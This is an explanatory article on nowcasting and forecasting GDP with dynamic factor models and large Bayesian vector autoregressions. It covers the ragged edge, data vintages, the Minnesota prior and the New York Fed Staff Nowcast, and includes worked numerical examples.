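# Nowcasting and forecasting the economy with large Bayesian vector autoregressions and big data

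## What nowcasting is and why many variables are a problem

Nowcasting means estimating the present state of the economy from data that come out before the official figures. The word combines "now" and "forecasting", and economists borrowed it from meteorology. The usual target is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, which statistical agencies compile once a quarter and publish weeks after the quarter ends. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013) also count the very recent past and the very near future as part of the "now" in their survey of the field, *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*.

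Hundreds of series carry some early information about GDP, but ordinary estimation fails when there are many variables and few years of data. The established solution is the dynamic factor model, which condenses the series into a few common ones. A large Bayesian vector autoregression instead lets each series depend on past values of all the others and uses a prior distribution to pull the coefficients towards simple values.

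### One quarter of US GDP

For the third quarter of 2026 (July to September), for example, the first monthly releases came from business surveys. Managers report whether orders and output are rising or falling, but not by how much, so economists call the results "soft" data, as opposed to "hard" data such as job counts and measured output. In a 2013 review, Bańbura and colleagues value these surveys for their timing, since no other monthly releases about the current quarter come earlier.

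The employment report normally comes out within about a week of the month's end. The September report, released on 2 October, showed 29,000 new jobs, while economists had expected 84,000 (Brown and Irwin, 2026, *U.S. adds 29,000 jobs in September, unemployment edges up*). The shortfall of 55,000 matters more for a nowcast than the 29,000, because a forecaster who expected 84,000 had already included that number in the estimate of GDP.

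Industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities, takes a little longer to be published. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives the delay as about 15 days in a performance evaluation of the release. The July figure came out on 18 August, and the September figure, in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), came out on 16 October.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, published its first estimate for the third quarter on 29 October, just over four weeks after the quarter had closed. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth of 3.4% at an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Growth within the quarter was 0.8%. On 25 November the BEA raised the annual rate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), mainly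 because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than it first estimated. That same day, with five weeks of the fourth quarter left, the Atlanta Fed's nowcasting model, GDPNow, already had an estimate of 2.9% for that quarter, which Chinn (2026) set beside the revised third-quarter figure in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*.

A revision of 0.9 percentage points is large but not extraordinary. BEA normally publishes three estimates of each quarter, about a month apart, and may revise again later. The releases collected on BEA's *GDP Price Index* page (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5%, 1.5% and then 2.2%. The estimates for the first quarter were 2.0%, 1.6% and 2.1%, and by the end of September the agency had revised the figure to 2.5%. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 went from 1.4% to 0.7% to 0.5%. Earlier research cited in *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo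 and Shekhar, 2026) found that the average revision over the long run, ignoring its sign, exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate.

Early indicators are also revised. In its August release, the Federal Reserve revised industrial production growth for June from 0.1% to 0.3%. According to the Federal Reserve, the monthly growth rate has changed by an average of 0.24 percentage points between the first and fourth estimates since 1987, and the first estimate had the right direction in about 85% of months. Monthly growth ranged from −0.1% to 0.8% between March and July 2026, so an average revision can be as large as the month's growth.

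### Ragged edge, mixed frequency, data vintages

An economist who sat down on 5 October 2026 to nowcast the third quarter had a dataset that ended like this:

| Series | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business surveys | known | known | known |
| Employment | known | known | known |
| Industrial production | known | known | missing |
| GDP (one figure for the quarter) | missing | missing | missing |

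This uneven end is called the *ragged edge*. A routine that needs complete rows would drop September, including the jobs report, which is the most recent hard data available. The last row shows a separate problem, *mixed frequency*. GDP has one value per quarter, employment has one per month, and share prices have one per trading day.

The pattern of gaps can also change. After the government shutdown of 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled its advance estimate for that year's third quarter and scheduled an initial estimate for 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter's end. It planned one further estimate in January instead of the usual two. A nowcasting method that assumes every series will arrive on its usual day would not have worked.

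A *data vintage* is the dataset as it stood on a given past date. Third-quarter growth is 3.4% in the vintage of 1 November 2026 and 4.3% in the vintage of 1 December. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old vintages of US series in an archive called ALFRED. It also publishes FRED-MD, a standard collection of more than a hundred monthly US series on subjects such as output, jobs, prices, money and interest rates. Researchers rely heavily on FRED-MD because it lets them test rival methods on the same variables, and because its stored vintages let them test each method on the data a forecaster had at the time, as Carriero and colleagues do.

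### What is big about the data

Cimadomo, Giannone and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting with large Bayesian vector autoregressions*, describe nowcasting as a "big data" problem, with the volume, variety and velocity that usually define one. Volume is the large number of series. Variety refers to their different frequencies, sources and precision, since they include both surveys and counts of output, and both first and revised estimates. Velocity is the speed at which new data arrive, and a forecaster has to incorporate each release within minutes.

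Francis Diebold used the term "Big Data" in August 2000 when discussing two papers on factor models, by Lucrezia Reichlin and Mark Watson, at the World Congress of the Econometric Society in Seattle. He wanted a short phrase to distinguish them from older work, which could handle only a few variables. Diebold (2020), in *On the Origin(s) of the Term "Big Data"*, regards this as almost certainly the first academic use in a title or abstract in statistics or econometrics, but not as the term's origin. The computer maker Silicon Graphics was already using it in advertisements and slide decks in the mid-1990s. Doug Laney introduced the three Vs in a 2001 research note.

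Macroeconomic datasets are tiny by computing standards. One that recurs in this literature has 131 monthly US series from January 1959 to December 2003. That makes 540 months and 70,740 numbers, well under a megabyte. The difficulty is that such datasets have many variables (*n*) and few time periods (*T*), which econometricians call "large *n*, small *T*". Researchers cannot increase *T* by collecting more months from past decades.

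### Counting the coefficients

A vector autoregression (VAR) makes the problem easy to measure. Put the values of all *n* variables in month *t* into one column, $Y_t$. A VAR with *p* lags is then

$$Y_t = c + A_1 Y_{t-1} + A_2 Y_{t-2} + \dots + A_p Y_{t-p} + u_t$$

Here $c$ is a column of *n* constants, each $A$ is an *n* × *n* table of coefficients, and $u_t$ holds the errors, the part of each variable that the past does not explain. Row *i* of the system is an ordinary regression of variable *i* on the last *p* values of every variable, itself included. So each equation has

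$$k = np + 1$$

coefficients, and the whole system has *n* times as many.

With three variables, such as employment, consumer prices and the central bank's interest rate, and 13 monthly lags, each equation has 3 × 13 + 1 = 40 coefficients. With 131 variables, each equation has 131 × 13 + 1 = 1,704 coefficients, and all 131 equations together have 131 × 1,704 = 223,224. That is more than three coefficients for every number in the dataset, not counting the 8,646 variances and covariances of the errors.

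Least squares, the standard way to estimate a regression, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the sample. Adding a variable can never raise that sum, because its coefficient can be set to zero. In practice it nearly always lowers the sum, because any two series are slightly correlated by chance over a finite stretch of history. Fitting a coefficient to this chance correlation, which will not recur in the next month's data, is called *overfitting*.

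The 1959–2003 dataset leaves 527 months for estimation after the first 13 are used as lags. With 41 or more variables, each equation has at least 534 coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those months perfectly, including the effects of one-off events such as strikes and snowstorms. Least squares therefore has no unique solution.

The damage starts much earlier, though. In a textbook regression with independent, normally distributed predictors and errors of variance σ², the average squared error inside the sample is about σ²(1 − *k*/*T*), while the expected squared error on a new observation is about σ²(1 + *k*/(*T* − *k* − 1)). Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, compared VARs of 3, 7, 20 and 131 variables with 13 lags, each time estimating on the most recent ten years. Putting *T* = 120 months into the two formulas gives:

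| Variables | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in all | Squared error in sample | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 0.67σ² | 1.51σ² |
| 7 | 92 | 644 | 0.23σ² | 4.41σ² |
| 20 | 261 | 5,220 | 0 | no unique estimate |
| 131 | 1,704 | 223,224 | 0 | no unique estimate |

If the added variables contain nothing useful, going from three variables to seven makes the model look nearly three times as accurate on past data but makes its forecasts nearly three times as inaccurate. The exact figures would differ for real economic series, which are persistent and correlated with one another, but the direction of both changes would be the same.

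Economists long responded by keeping VARs small, with three to about ten variables. But leaving out a variable can distort the coefficients of those that remain. Bańbura and colleagues give the example of the "price puzzle", in which prices in small VARs seem to rise after the central bank tightens policy. Earlier work they cite traced this to the omission of forward-looking series that central bankers watch, such as commodity prices.

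Forecasters can use all the variables in two ways. Factor models replace the many series with a few common factors before estimating anything else. Bayesian VARs keep every series but shrink the coefficients towards simple values, so that only a strong pattern in the data can move them far from those values.

### How to judge a forecast

A close fit to the past is no evidence in favour of either remedy, since enough coefficients will fit any past at all. Researchers therefore run *out-of-sample* tests. They estimate the model on data up to some month *T*, forecast *h* months ahead, record the error, move forward one month and start again. Bańbura and colleagues did this for 1970 to 2003, with horizons of up to a year. Averaging the squared errors over the *N* forecasts gives the mean squared forecast error:

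$$\text{MSFE}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{T}\left(\hat{y}_{T+h|T} - y_{T+h}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}$ is the forecast made in month *T* and $y_{T+h}$ the outcome. The number means little by itself, because some variables are harder to forecast than others. Dividing it by the MSFE of a simple benchmark gives the *relative forecast error*, and a value below one means that the model beat the benchmark. In the 2010 paper the benchmark is a random walk with drift, which predicts that each variable will go on from its latest value at its average past pace.

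Suppose a model misses three outcomes by 0.5, −1.0 and 0.5 points, and the benchmark misses them by 1.0, −1.0 and 2.0. The mean squared errors are 0.5 and 2.0, so the relative error is 0.25. Many papers take square roots first, which makes the relative error 0.5 for the same forecasts. The abbreviation RMSFE is easy to misread because the R stands for "relative" in the 2010 paper and for "root" in much other work.

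Test results also depend on which vintage of the data is used. The 2010 paper uses a single dataset that ends in 2003, so a forecast dated 1975 relies on figures that include later revisions. For each week from 2005 to early 2018, Cimadomo and colleagues gave their models only the data that an economist would have had that week. This kind of test is harder to set up but much closer to real nowcasting. It still requires choosing which official estimate to compare the nowcast with. A nowcast of 2.0% for the second quarter of 2026 was half a percentage point too high against the first estimate and 0.2 points too low against the third.

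Squared errors measure only the accuracy of the central forecast. Policymakers also want to know how far off it might be, and many models supply a whole probability distribution for the outcome. The *log predictive score* is the logarithm of the probability density that this distribution assigned to the actual outcome; higher is better. For example, two forecasters might both expect growth of 2.0%, with normal distributions whose standard deviations are 0.5 and 2 percentage points. If growth turns out to be 2.2%, the more confident forecaster scores −0.31 and the more cautious one −1.62. If it turns out to be 4.3%, they score −10.8 and −2.3. The two forecasters have the same squared error in each case, but on the log score one surprise like the second outweighs the confident forecaster's advantage over several quarters like the first.

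## Factor models: summarising many series in a few

Most economic series rise and fall together over the business cycle. In a recession, output, orders, hiring and imports usually all fall, so a few common series can account for much of the movement in a hundred. A dynamic factor model (DFM) estimates these common series, called *factors*, and uses them to forecast the other series, including GDP. The factors are not directly observable, and estimating them from incomplete data is most of the work.

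### The two equations

Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, call the DFM the "popular front-runner" among methods for large macroeconomic datasets. In its standard form it has two equations:

$$x_t = \Lambda f_t + e_t$$

$$f_t = \Phi_1 f_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_q f_{t-q} + \eta_t$$

In the first equation, $x_t$ is the column of *n* observed series in month *t*, and $f_t$ holds the *r* factors, with *r* much smaller than *n*. The *n* × *r* table $\Lambda$ contains the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The factors don't explain everything, and $e_t$ holds the remaining noise specific to each series, such as the effect of a strike at one carmaker or the sampling error of a survey. The second equation is a small VAR with *q* lags. Each $\Phi$ is an *r* × *r* table of coefficients, and $\eta_t$ holds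 the new shocks to the factors.

The standard model also assumes that the noise in one series is unrelated to the noise in any other, so two series can be correlated only because both respond to the factors. If there is a single factor and all variables have a variance of one, two series with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 must have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

This assumption greatly reduces the number of parameters. For the dataset of 131 US series, a model with three factors and two lags has 548 parameters: 393 loadings, 131 noise variances, 18 coefficients in the factor VAR, and 6 variances and covariances of the factor shocks. The unrestricted VAR with 13 lags has 223,224 coefficients.

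The factors have no natural unit, since doubling them and halving the loadings leaves every fitted value unchanged, so researchers fix the scale by convention. A factor's name, such as "labour factor", describes the series that load on it.

### From raw series to a nowcast

The easiest estimation method to follow is the two-step procedure Doz, Giannone and Reichlin published in 2011. It estimates the factors roughly by principal components, then refines the estimates with the Kalman filter.

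Before either step, the economist transforms each series so that its mean and variance stay roughly constant, usually by replacing levels with monthly growth rates. The economist then *standardises* the series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If industrial production grows by 0.2% in an average month, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, growth of 0.5% becomes (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5. Without this, job counts in the tens of thousands would outweigh growth rates of a few tenths of a percent.

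The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised series with the largest possible variance, given that the squared weights sum to one. The second does the same for the remaining variation, and so on. If three series all have correlations of 0.6 with one another, the first component weights them equally and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The three series have a total variance of 3, so this one component captures 73% of it.

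Factor estimates become more precise as series are added, whereas least squares fails in a VAR with too many variables. For example, if every series equals the factor plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the average of ten series has a variance of 0.1, and the noise in the average of a hundred has a variance of 0.01.

Principal components require complete rows, so in the earlier ragged-edge example of 5 October 2026, the economist would compute them on data up to August. Regressing each series on the components gives the loadings and the noise variances. Regressing the components on their own past gives the $\Phi$ coefficients.

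The Kalman filter then goes through the dataset month by month, including the latest months, for which some figures are not yet available. Suppose there is one factor with a $\Phi$ of 0.8, and its estimate for August is 1.0, so the prediction for September is 0.8. The September surveys and job figures are already out, and if they are stronger than a factor of 0.8 would imply, the filter raises the estimate, giving more weight to the less noisy series. Industrial production for September is missing, so the filter skips it, and the updated factor provides a forecast of it.

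The same procedure handles gaps in the middle of a series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect data for the October 2025 US unemployment rate because of the government shutdown, and it cancelled that month's consumer price index. O'Trakoun (2025) calls the gaps historically unprecedented in *Phantom Figures*. A routine that requires an unbroken series would need a made-up value for that month.

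The last step is to get from a monthly factor to quarterly GDP. One way is to average the factor over each quarter and regress GDP growth on it. Another is to treat GDP as a monthly series that nobody observes except through its quarterly totals. Quarterly growth compares the average level of three months with the average level of the three before, which gives approximately

$$g^{Q3} \approx \tfrac{1}{3}g^{May} + \tfrac{2}{3}g^{Jun} + g^{Jul} + \tfrac{2}{3}g^{Aug} + \tfrac{1}{3}g^{Sep}$$

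July's growth gets more weight than September's because a jump in July raises the level of the series in all three months of the third quarter, while a jump in September raises it in only one. With monthly growth of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2%, quarterly growth is 0.63%, or about 2.6% at an annual rate.

### How a release changes the nowcast

When new figures come out, the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum of surprises:

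$$\text{new nowcast} - \text{old nowcast} = \sum_j w_j\,(x_j - \hat{x}_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the published figure and $\hat{x}_j$ is the model's forecast of it just before publication. Economists call the difference *news*. If the forecast for industrial production growth is 0.2% and the published figure is 0.5%, the news is 0.3 percentage points. With a weight of 0.4, the nowcast rises by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 percentage points. If the forecast had been 0.7%, the same published figure would have lowered the nowcast by 0.08 points.

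The benchmark for a data release is the model's forecast, not Wall Street's. The jobs report for September 2026 fell short of economists' forecasts, but if a model had predicted 20,000 new jobs, the actual 29,000 would have been a positive surprise.

The weights come from the estimated parameters. For a single release and a single factor, the weight is

$$w = \frac{b\,\ell\,v}{\ell^2 v + s}$$

where $\ell$ is the loading of the released series, $b$ is the effect of the factor on GDP growth, $v$ is the variance of the remaining error in the factor estimate and $s$ is the variance of the series' own noise. Take $\ell$ = 1, $b$ = 0.8, and $v$ = $s$ = 0.1. Half of the variance of a surprise then comes from the factor and half from noise, so the filter raises the factor by half of the surprise, 0.15. GDP growth goes up by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which is the example above.

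Now suppose a good survey came out first and cut $v$ to 0.025. The weight on industrial production falls to 0.16, and the same surprise adds only about 0.05 points. A series' influence therefore depends on when it is published as well as on how closely it follows the economy. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, found this pattern in actual weights averaged over 75 quarters. Surveys mattered considerably more at the start of a quarter, and their weights declined towards zero as hard data arrived.

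With several releases at once, the weights also reflect how the series move together, so a surprise can be hard to interpret on its own. Charles, De Antonio Liedo and colleagues, who built open-source software for interpreting news with factor models, give the example of unexpectedly high inflation, which can raise or lower the GDP nowcast depending on the other news. High inflation suggests strong demand if output is also strong, but a supply problem if output is weak.

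Most revisions to the nowcast are modest. On 5 April 2019 the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) raised its second-quarter nowcast by 0.3 percentage points to 1.9%, mainly because of a survey of manufacturers.

### From Stock and Watson to the New York Fed

Cimadomo and colleagues trace the use of factor models in macroeconomics to two papers of 1977, one by Geweke and one by Sargent and Sims. Economists began applying them to hundreds of series around the turn of the century. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), James Stock and Mark Watson condensed 215 monthly US series into a few principal components and used them to forecast eight variables from six months to two years ahead. Over the test period, 1970 to 1998, these forecasts were more accurate than those of small VARs and of models that used only a variable's own past.

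Stock and Watson's forecasting method did not yet deal with data released on different days. In *Nowcasting* (2008), Giannone, Reichlin and Small handled this by combining principal components with the Kalman filter. They applied the method to about 200 US series and updated the GDP nowcast after every release within the month, which let them measure how much each release contributed. Central banks had been reading monthly data in roughly the order of release for decades, but they relied on judgement to weigh, for example, a weak survey against a strong jobs report.

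The best-known public descendant is the Staff Nowcast of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which began weekly publication in April 2016. Bok, Caratelli, Giannone and colleagues (2018) describe its original design in *Macroeconomic nowcasting and forecasting with big data*. All series loaded on one global factor, and subgroups loaded on additional factors for surveys ("soft" data), real activity and the labour market.

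The pandemic broke it. Payroll employment fell by 20.2 million in April 2020, and swings of that size in many input series made the model hard to estimate. The bank suspended publication in September 2021 and resumed it on 8 September 2023 with a rebuilt model. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe the changes:

| | Original version | 2023 version |
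|---|---|---|
| Factors | global, soft, real, labour | global, soft, nominal, labour, COVID |
| Each factor depends on | its own past | the past of all factors |
| Size of typical shocks | constant | changes over time, with separate outliers |
| Average GDP growth | constant | follows a slow trend |
| Estimation sample | latest 15 years | since January 1985 |
| Series | 37 | 35 |
| Published result | one number | one number with 50% and 68% bands |

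The new treatment of shocks does the most to protect the model against another year like 2020. If one series has a run of large errors, the model raises its estimate of the variance of that series' noise and gives the series less weight. If many related series have large errors together, the model instead raises the variance of their common factor. For one-off extremes, it can multiply the usual standard deviation by a number between 2 and 5. The COVID factor is cruder because it is set to zero outside March to September 2020.

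These additions rule out the simple two-step method, so the New York Fed uses a *Gibbs sampler*, which draws random values of the factors given the parameters, then of the parameters given the factors, and repeats this many times. The spread of the draws gives the probability bands. The rebuilt model is also Bayesian in a stronger sense, because it uses a version of the Minnesota prior, which is standard in Bayesian VARs, to pull the coefficients of the factor VAR towards zero.

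Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts the new model would have produced in 2020. After April's employment figures, its estimate of second-quarter growth fell to an annual rate of −143.1%, which is impossible because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. The final estimate was −36.6%, against an official first estimate of −32.9%. They conclude that the model processes large surprises effectively, which is fair for the final estimate but overstated for the weeks before it. The model also included a COVID factor that nobody could have designed in April 2020. In the quieter years from 2006 to 2019, the old and new versions were about equally accurate.

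The nowcast changes in response to surprises and revised data. It also changes when the model's parameters are revised, since the bank re-estimates the model every quarter. Almuzara and colleagues attribute 6.3% of the total movement in 2017–2019 and 19.0% in 2021–2022 to revised parameters and outlier adjustments. Surveys were the largest source of movement in both periods, accounting for just over a fifth.

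The Staff Nowcast kept running through the government shutdown of 2025, when official GDP figures stopped. On 31 October it put third-quarter growth at 2.35%, with an even chance that the true figure lay between 1.32% and 3.41%, according to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*. It was still in regular use a year later, when Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) plotted the nowcast of 23 October 2026 alongside GDPNow and a survey of forecasters.

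### Objections and replies

A factor model requires the user to choose the number of factors. Bai and Ng proposed a widely used rule in 2002, which is to pick the *r* that minimizes

$$IC(r) = \ln S(r) + r\,\frac{n+T}{nT}\,\ln\frac{nT}{n+T}$$

where $S(r)$ is the average squared noise that remains with *r* factors. More factors always reduce the first term, and the second charges a price for each. With 131 series and 540 months the price is 0.044, so another factor has to reduce the remaining noise by at least 4.3%. The rule measures how well the factors fit the dataset as a whole, however, and a factor that explains a block of price series may do nothing for GDP. Cimadomo and colleagues add that forecasters usually ignore the uncertainty in this choice when they report how sure they are. The assumption of linearity may also inflate the number. In forecasts of US data, Chernis and colleagues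 found that they needed fewer factors when they let each series respond to them along a curve.

Standard factor models also need stationary data, and converting levels to growth rates loses information. For instance, consumption cannot grow faster than income forever, so an unusually high level of consumption relative to income can help predict future growth. A VAR can use the levels directly, though researchers have since developed factor models for non-stationary data, as Cimadomo and colleagues acknowledge. The loss probably matters little for a nowcast, because such gaps tend to take years to close, but it should matter more for long-range forecasts.

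Even growth rates are not entirely stationary. Average US growth declined gradually, mostly in the early 2000s, so the 2023 Staff Nowcast includes a trend.

A more serious complaint is that, in the standard equations, a shock to the factor reaches every series in the same month, although firms often cut orders well before they cut staff. In a Bayesian VAR, each series can respond to the others with its own delays, which Cimadomo and colleagues count among the method's main advantages. Factor models can loosen the same-month assumption too. *Nowcasting Business Cycles*, by D'Agostino, Giannone, Lenza and Modugno, allows different indicators to lead or lag the common cycle. In the rebuilt Staff Nowcast, a fall in the soft factor can now lower the labour factor in later months, but series within the same group still respond together.

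O'Keeffe and Petrova raise a problem specific to GDP, which is by definition the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The Staff Nowcast does not impose this identity. It gives unexpectedly high imports a positive weight, even though the identity subtracts them, and gives consumption a small weight, even though consumption is about 70% of GDP.

An alternative to the Staff Nowcast also uses factors, but it nowcasts each component of GDP and then adds them up. In early 2025, companies seem to have stockpiled foreign goods ahead of new tariffs, and the two models' nowcasts diverged. On 18 April the Staff Nowcast for first-quarter growth was 2.58%, while the component model gave −3.16%. Official growth, published twelve days later, was −0.3%, so both missed by about 2.9 points in opposite directions. Stockpiled imports also count as inventories, which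 cancels their effect on GDP, but the inventory figures were not yet out. Without the import surprises, the component model would have given −0.79%. Over a longer historical sample, the component model's typical error was 15% smaller than that of the Staff Nowcast.

In *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?* (2006), Boivin and Ng questioned whether more data help. Averaging removes noise only if the noise in different series is unrelated. Suppose ten series each contain the factor plus independent noise with a variance of 1, so that their average has a noise variance of 0.1. If we add ten sub-indices of a single survey that all share the same noise, also with a variance of 1, the simple average of the twenty has a noise variance of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.275. Principal components give the sub-indices 61% of the weight because they are so highly correlated, which raises the noise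 variance to about 0.38. In real forecasts, Boivin and Ng also found that factors from as few as 40 pre-screened series often did as well as factors from all 147, or better.

One remedy is to choose the series more carefully. The New York Fed uses 35, far fewer than the roughly 200 of Giannone, Reichlin and Small, and it dropped capacity utilization in 2023 because it duplicated industrial production. Another remedy is to model the shared noise. The soft factor absorbs movements that surveys share with one another but not with the rest of the economy, so that optimism across ten surveys is not mistaken for a boom. Both remedies require the modeller to know in advance which series are closely related.

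## Bayesian shrinkage and the Minnesota prior

The prior distribution in a Bayesian VAR describes which coefficient values a forecaster finds plausible before looking at the data. Estimation combines the prior with the data and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

### One coefficient

Suppose a regression of employment growth on last month's building permits gives a least-squares coefficient of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20. The forecaster doubts that permits matter much, and uses a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The combined estimate, or *posterior mean*, weights each number by one over its variance:

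$$\frac{0.40/0.20^2 + 0/0.10^2}{1/0.20^2 + 1/0.10^2} = \frac{10}{25 + 100} = 0.08$$

The prior shrinks the least-squares estimate to a fifth of its size. If a longer sample gave the same estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.05, the same prior would shrink it only to 0.32.

Whether shrinkage helps depends on the true coefficient. If it is 0.10, least squares has an expected squared error of 0.04. The shrunken estimate is too low by 0.08 on average, but it varies much less from sample to sample, so its expected squared error is only 0.008. If the true coefficient is 0.40, the shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of 0.104, much worse than least squares. Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error when the true coefficient is between about -0.24 and 0.24. In a VAR with thousands of coefficients, most of the true values are probably well inside that range.

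The usual alternative is to choose a few predictors and drop the rest. Litterman (1986) argues in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that including a variable and excluding it are both extreme choices. Including it in a least-squares regression implies that nothing is known about its coefficient, while excluding it implies that the coefficient is known to be exactly zero. Economists who partly believe many theories of the business cycle have knowledge that falls between these extremes.

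Litterman illustrated the point with artificial data. In each of 3,000 trials he drew six coefficients from normal distributions centred on zero, generated 13 noisy observations and estimated the coefficients. Least squares with all six variables had an average total squared error of 4.23. Keeping only the most important variable reduced this to 0.90, and keeping all six but shrinking their coefficients reduced it to 0.62. This comparison favours the Bayesian method, as he admits, because the prior was the distribution that had produced the coefficients. But a prior with four times the correct variance still gave an error of 0.81. With 31 observations and very little noise, the shrunken and unshrunken estimates were equally good.

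### The Minnesota prior

Litterman worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and the prior he developed there takes its name from the state. It starts from the observation that many economic series behave roughly like a random walk with drift. Write $(A_\ell)_{ij}$ for the effect of variable *j*, ℓ months earlier, on variable *i*. In the notation of Bańbura and colleagues, the prior for each coefficient is normal, with mean

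$$E[(A_\ell)_{ij}] = \begin{cases} \delta_i & \text{if } j = i \text{ and } \ell = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and variance

$$\text{Var}[(A_\ell)_{ij}] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda^2}{\ell^2} & \text{if } j = i \\[2ex] \vartheta\,\dfrac{\lambda^2}{\ell^2}\,\dfrac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2} & \text{if } j \neq i \end{cases}$$

The value of $\delta_i$ is 1 for a highly persistent variable, such as the price level, and 0 for one that returns to its mean, such as a growth rate. With $\delta_i = 0$, the prior describes white noise, which past values do not help to predict. Litterman originally set $\delta_i$ to 1 for every variable, including output growth, though he conceded that a lower value might be better for output growth. The constant has a flat prior, so the data alone determine it.

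The tightness λ is the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on a variable's own first lag. As λ approaches zero the estimates approach the prior means whatever the data, and as it goes to infinity they approach least squares. Dividing by ℓ² reflects the belief that last month is more informative than last year. The factor ϑ, between 0 and 1, expresses extra doubt about the lags of other variables. With λ = 0.1, ϑ = 0.25 and two variables of equal volatility, the prior standard deviations are:

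| Lag | Own lag | Lag of the other variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Because the prior tightens gradually at longer lags, the choice of how many lags to include matters less. Stopping at lag 4 without such a prior implausibly treats the fourth lag's coefficient as wholly unknown and the fifth's as exactly zero.

The ratio $\sigma_i^2/\sigma_j^2$ corrects for units. In an equation that predicts an interest rate from employment, the typical monthly forecast error might be 0.2 percentage points for the interest rate and 50,000 jobs for employment. If the dataset records jobs in thousands, the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on the first lag of employment is 0.05 × 0.2/50 = 0.0002. If it records them in millions, the standard deviation is 0.2. Either way, the prior implies that an unexpected 50,000 jobs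 would typically move the interest rate by about 0.01 percentage points.

Researchers estimate each σ from the residuals of a regression of the variable on its own past, so the prior depends slightly on the data. Litterman preferred the standard deviation of these residuals to that of the variable itself because he suspected that variables respond to each other in proportion to their unexpected movements.

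His first test used seven quarterly US series with six lags, which makes 43 coefficients per equation. The table shows root mean squared errors for 1971–1975, relative to a forecast of no change and averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters:

| Variable | No prior | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
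| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Short-term interest rate | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Using a prior matters far more here than its exact tightness. With or without the prior, the model's forecasts of investment were less accurate than a no-change forecast.

Litterman had picked λ = 0.2 after seeing these results, so he ran a second test on the following years, 1976–1979. He compared the BVAR with two commercial forecasters, Data Resources and Chase. The BVAR's inflation forecasts were more accurate than either firm's at every horizon, but Data Resources forecast unemployment better.

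From May 1980 he issued monthly forecasts with a similar six-variable model. The first forecast was for unemployment to rise from 6.1% to above 11% by the end of 1982, while three commercial services expected a peak between 7.5% and 8.2%. Unemployment actually peaked at 10.8% in late 1982. One success proves little about a method, but this one helped answer the complaint that unadjusted BVAR forecasts were too "wild".

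*Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (Doan, Litterman and Sims, 1984) used ten variables and also improved on equations that used only a variable's own past. Although the prior dampened the variables' responses to one another, the estimates still showed considerable interaction. But economists did not yet trust shrinkage alone in larger systems. Bańbura and colleagues recount that when Litterman built a 40-variable model, he also set many coefficients to exactly zero, which left about ten variables in each equation.

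### Why conjugacy makes large systems fast

Litterman's version treats the variances of the errors as known and their covariances as zero, which lets forecasters estimate each equation separately. But the covariances are plainly not zero, since a month with unexpectedly strong output usually has unexpectedly strong hiring too. Calculating the probability that output falls while inflation rises requires those covariances.

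The common solution is the *normal-inverse-Wishart* prior. It treats the *n* × *n* table Σ of error variances and covariances as unknown:

$$\Sigma \sim IW(S_0, \alpha_0), \qquad \text{vec}(B) \mid \Sigma \sim N\big(\text{vec}(B_0),\ \Sigma \otimes \Omega_0\big)$$

The inverse Wishart (*IW*) is a probability distribution for covariance matrices. $S_0$ sets its scale, and $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly it is concentrated. The matrix $B$ holds all the coefficients, $B_0$ holds their prior means, and "vec" stacks a matrix's columns into one long column. The Kronecker product, ⊗, replaces each entry of Σ with that entry times $\Omega_0$.

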